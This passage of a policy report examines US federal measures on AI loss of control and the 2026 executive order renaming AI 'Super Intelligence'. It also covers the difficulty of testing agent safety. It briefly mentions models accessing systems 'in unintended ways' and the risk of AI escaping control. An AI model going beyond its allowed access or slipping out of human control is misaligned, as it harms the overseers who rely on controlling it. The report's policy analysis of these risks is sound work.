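| AI Action Plan (2025) | Calls for research on controlling AI systems | Federal agencies |
| Statement on the Commerce center (2025) | Not mentioned | Nobody |
| Order 14409 (June 2026) | Not part of the cyber benchmark | Nobody |
| Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | Requires systems in government use to be controllable | National security agencies |
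| White House accord (September 2026) | Models must not access systems "in unintended ways" | Six companies, voluntarily |

Contrary to a strong version of the narrowing thesis, the federal government still considers loss of control when it funds research and chooses systems for its own use. But it no longer has a binding rule that requires developers to tell it about this danger in models meant for the public. The September accord moved partway back toward such a rule, but it leaves the checking to the companies and the evaluators they hire. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked in the AP report what role government testing is supposed to play in such an arrangement.

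Part of the gap is technical. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. Earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. An agency would struggle to write a loss-of-control benchmark even if officials wanted one. This difficulty does not explain why the 2025 statement left the subject out, because the statement assigned other work whose methods were also still being developed.

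### "Super Intelligence" as a test of renaming

On September 29, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires them to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing regulations or contracts.

The order is a useful test case because, for now, it changes only a name. Section 3 gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing statute, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so a simple program for sorting job applications could count as super intelligence.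 Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

This is pure relabeling, unlike the 2025 renaming of the Commerce center, when Secretary Lutnick announced a new name and a new list of tasks together. The center's critics and defenders could therefore each cite half of the announcement.

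The White House said in a fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, that "super intelligence" "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology. Hindustan Times reported that the new name was also meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called such labels "just marketing" in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Officials avoided "safety" because it suggested regulation and adopted "super" because it suggests achievement, and both choices make restraint sound less natural.

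The new term also has an older, narrower meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the word in roughly that sense. It covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. As the White House uses the term, a ban on super intelligence would cover all AI.

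That could make the most extreme loss-of-control risks harder to discuss inside the government, because the usual word for the systems that might cause them now also covers spam filters. There is no public evidence so far that the confusion has affected a decision. The term may not last. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, doubted that it would catch on with the public.

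The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. He also had to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. According to Mondaq's analysis, the proposal could arguably include preemption of state laws, and many federal contracts, grant programs and reporting requirements borrow the existing definition. If Congress adopted a new one, some of those rules could cover different systems than they do now.
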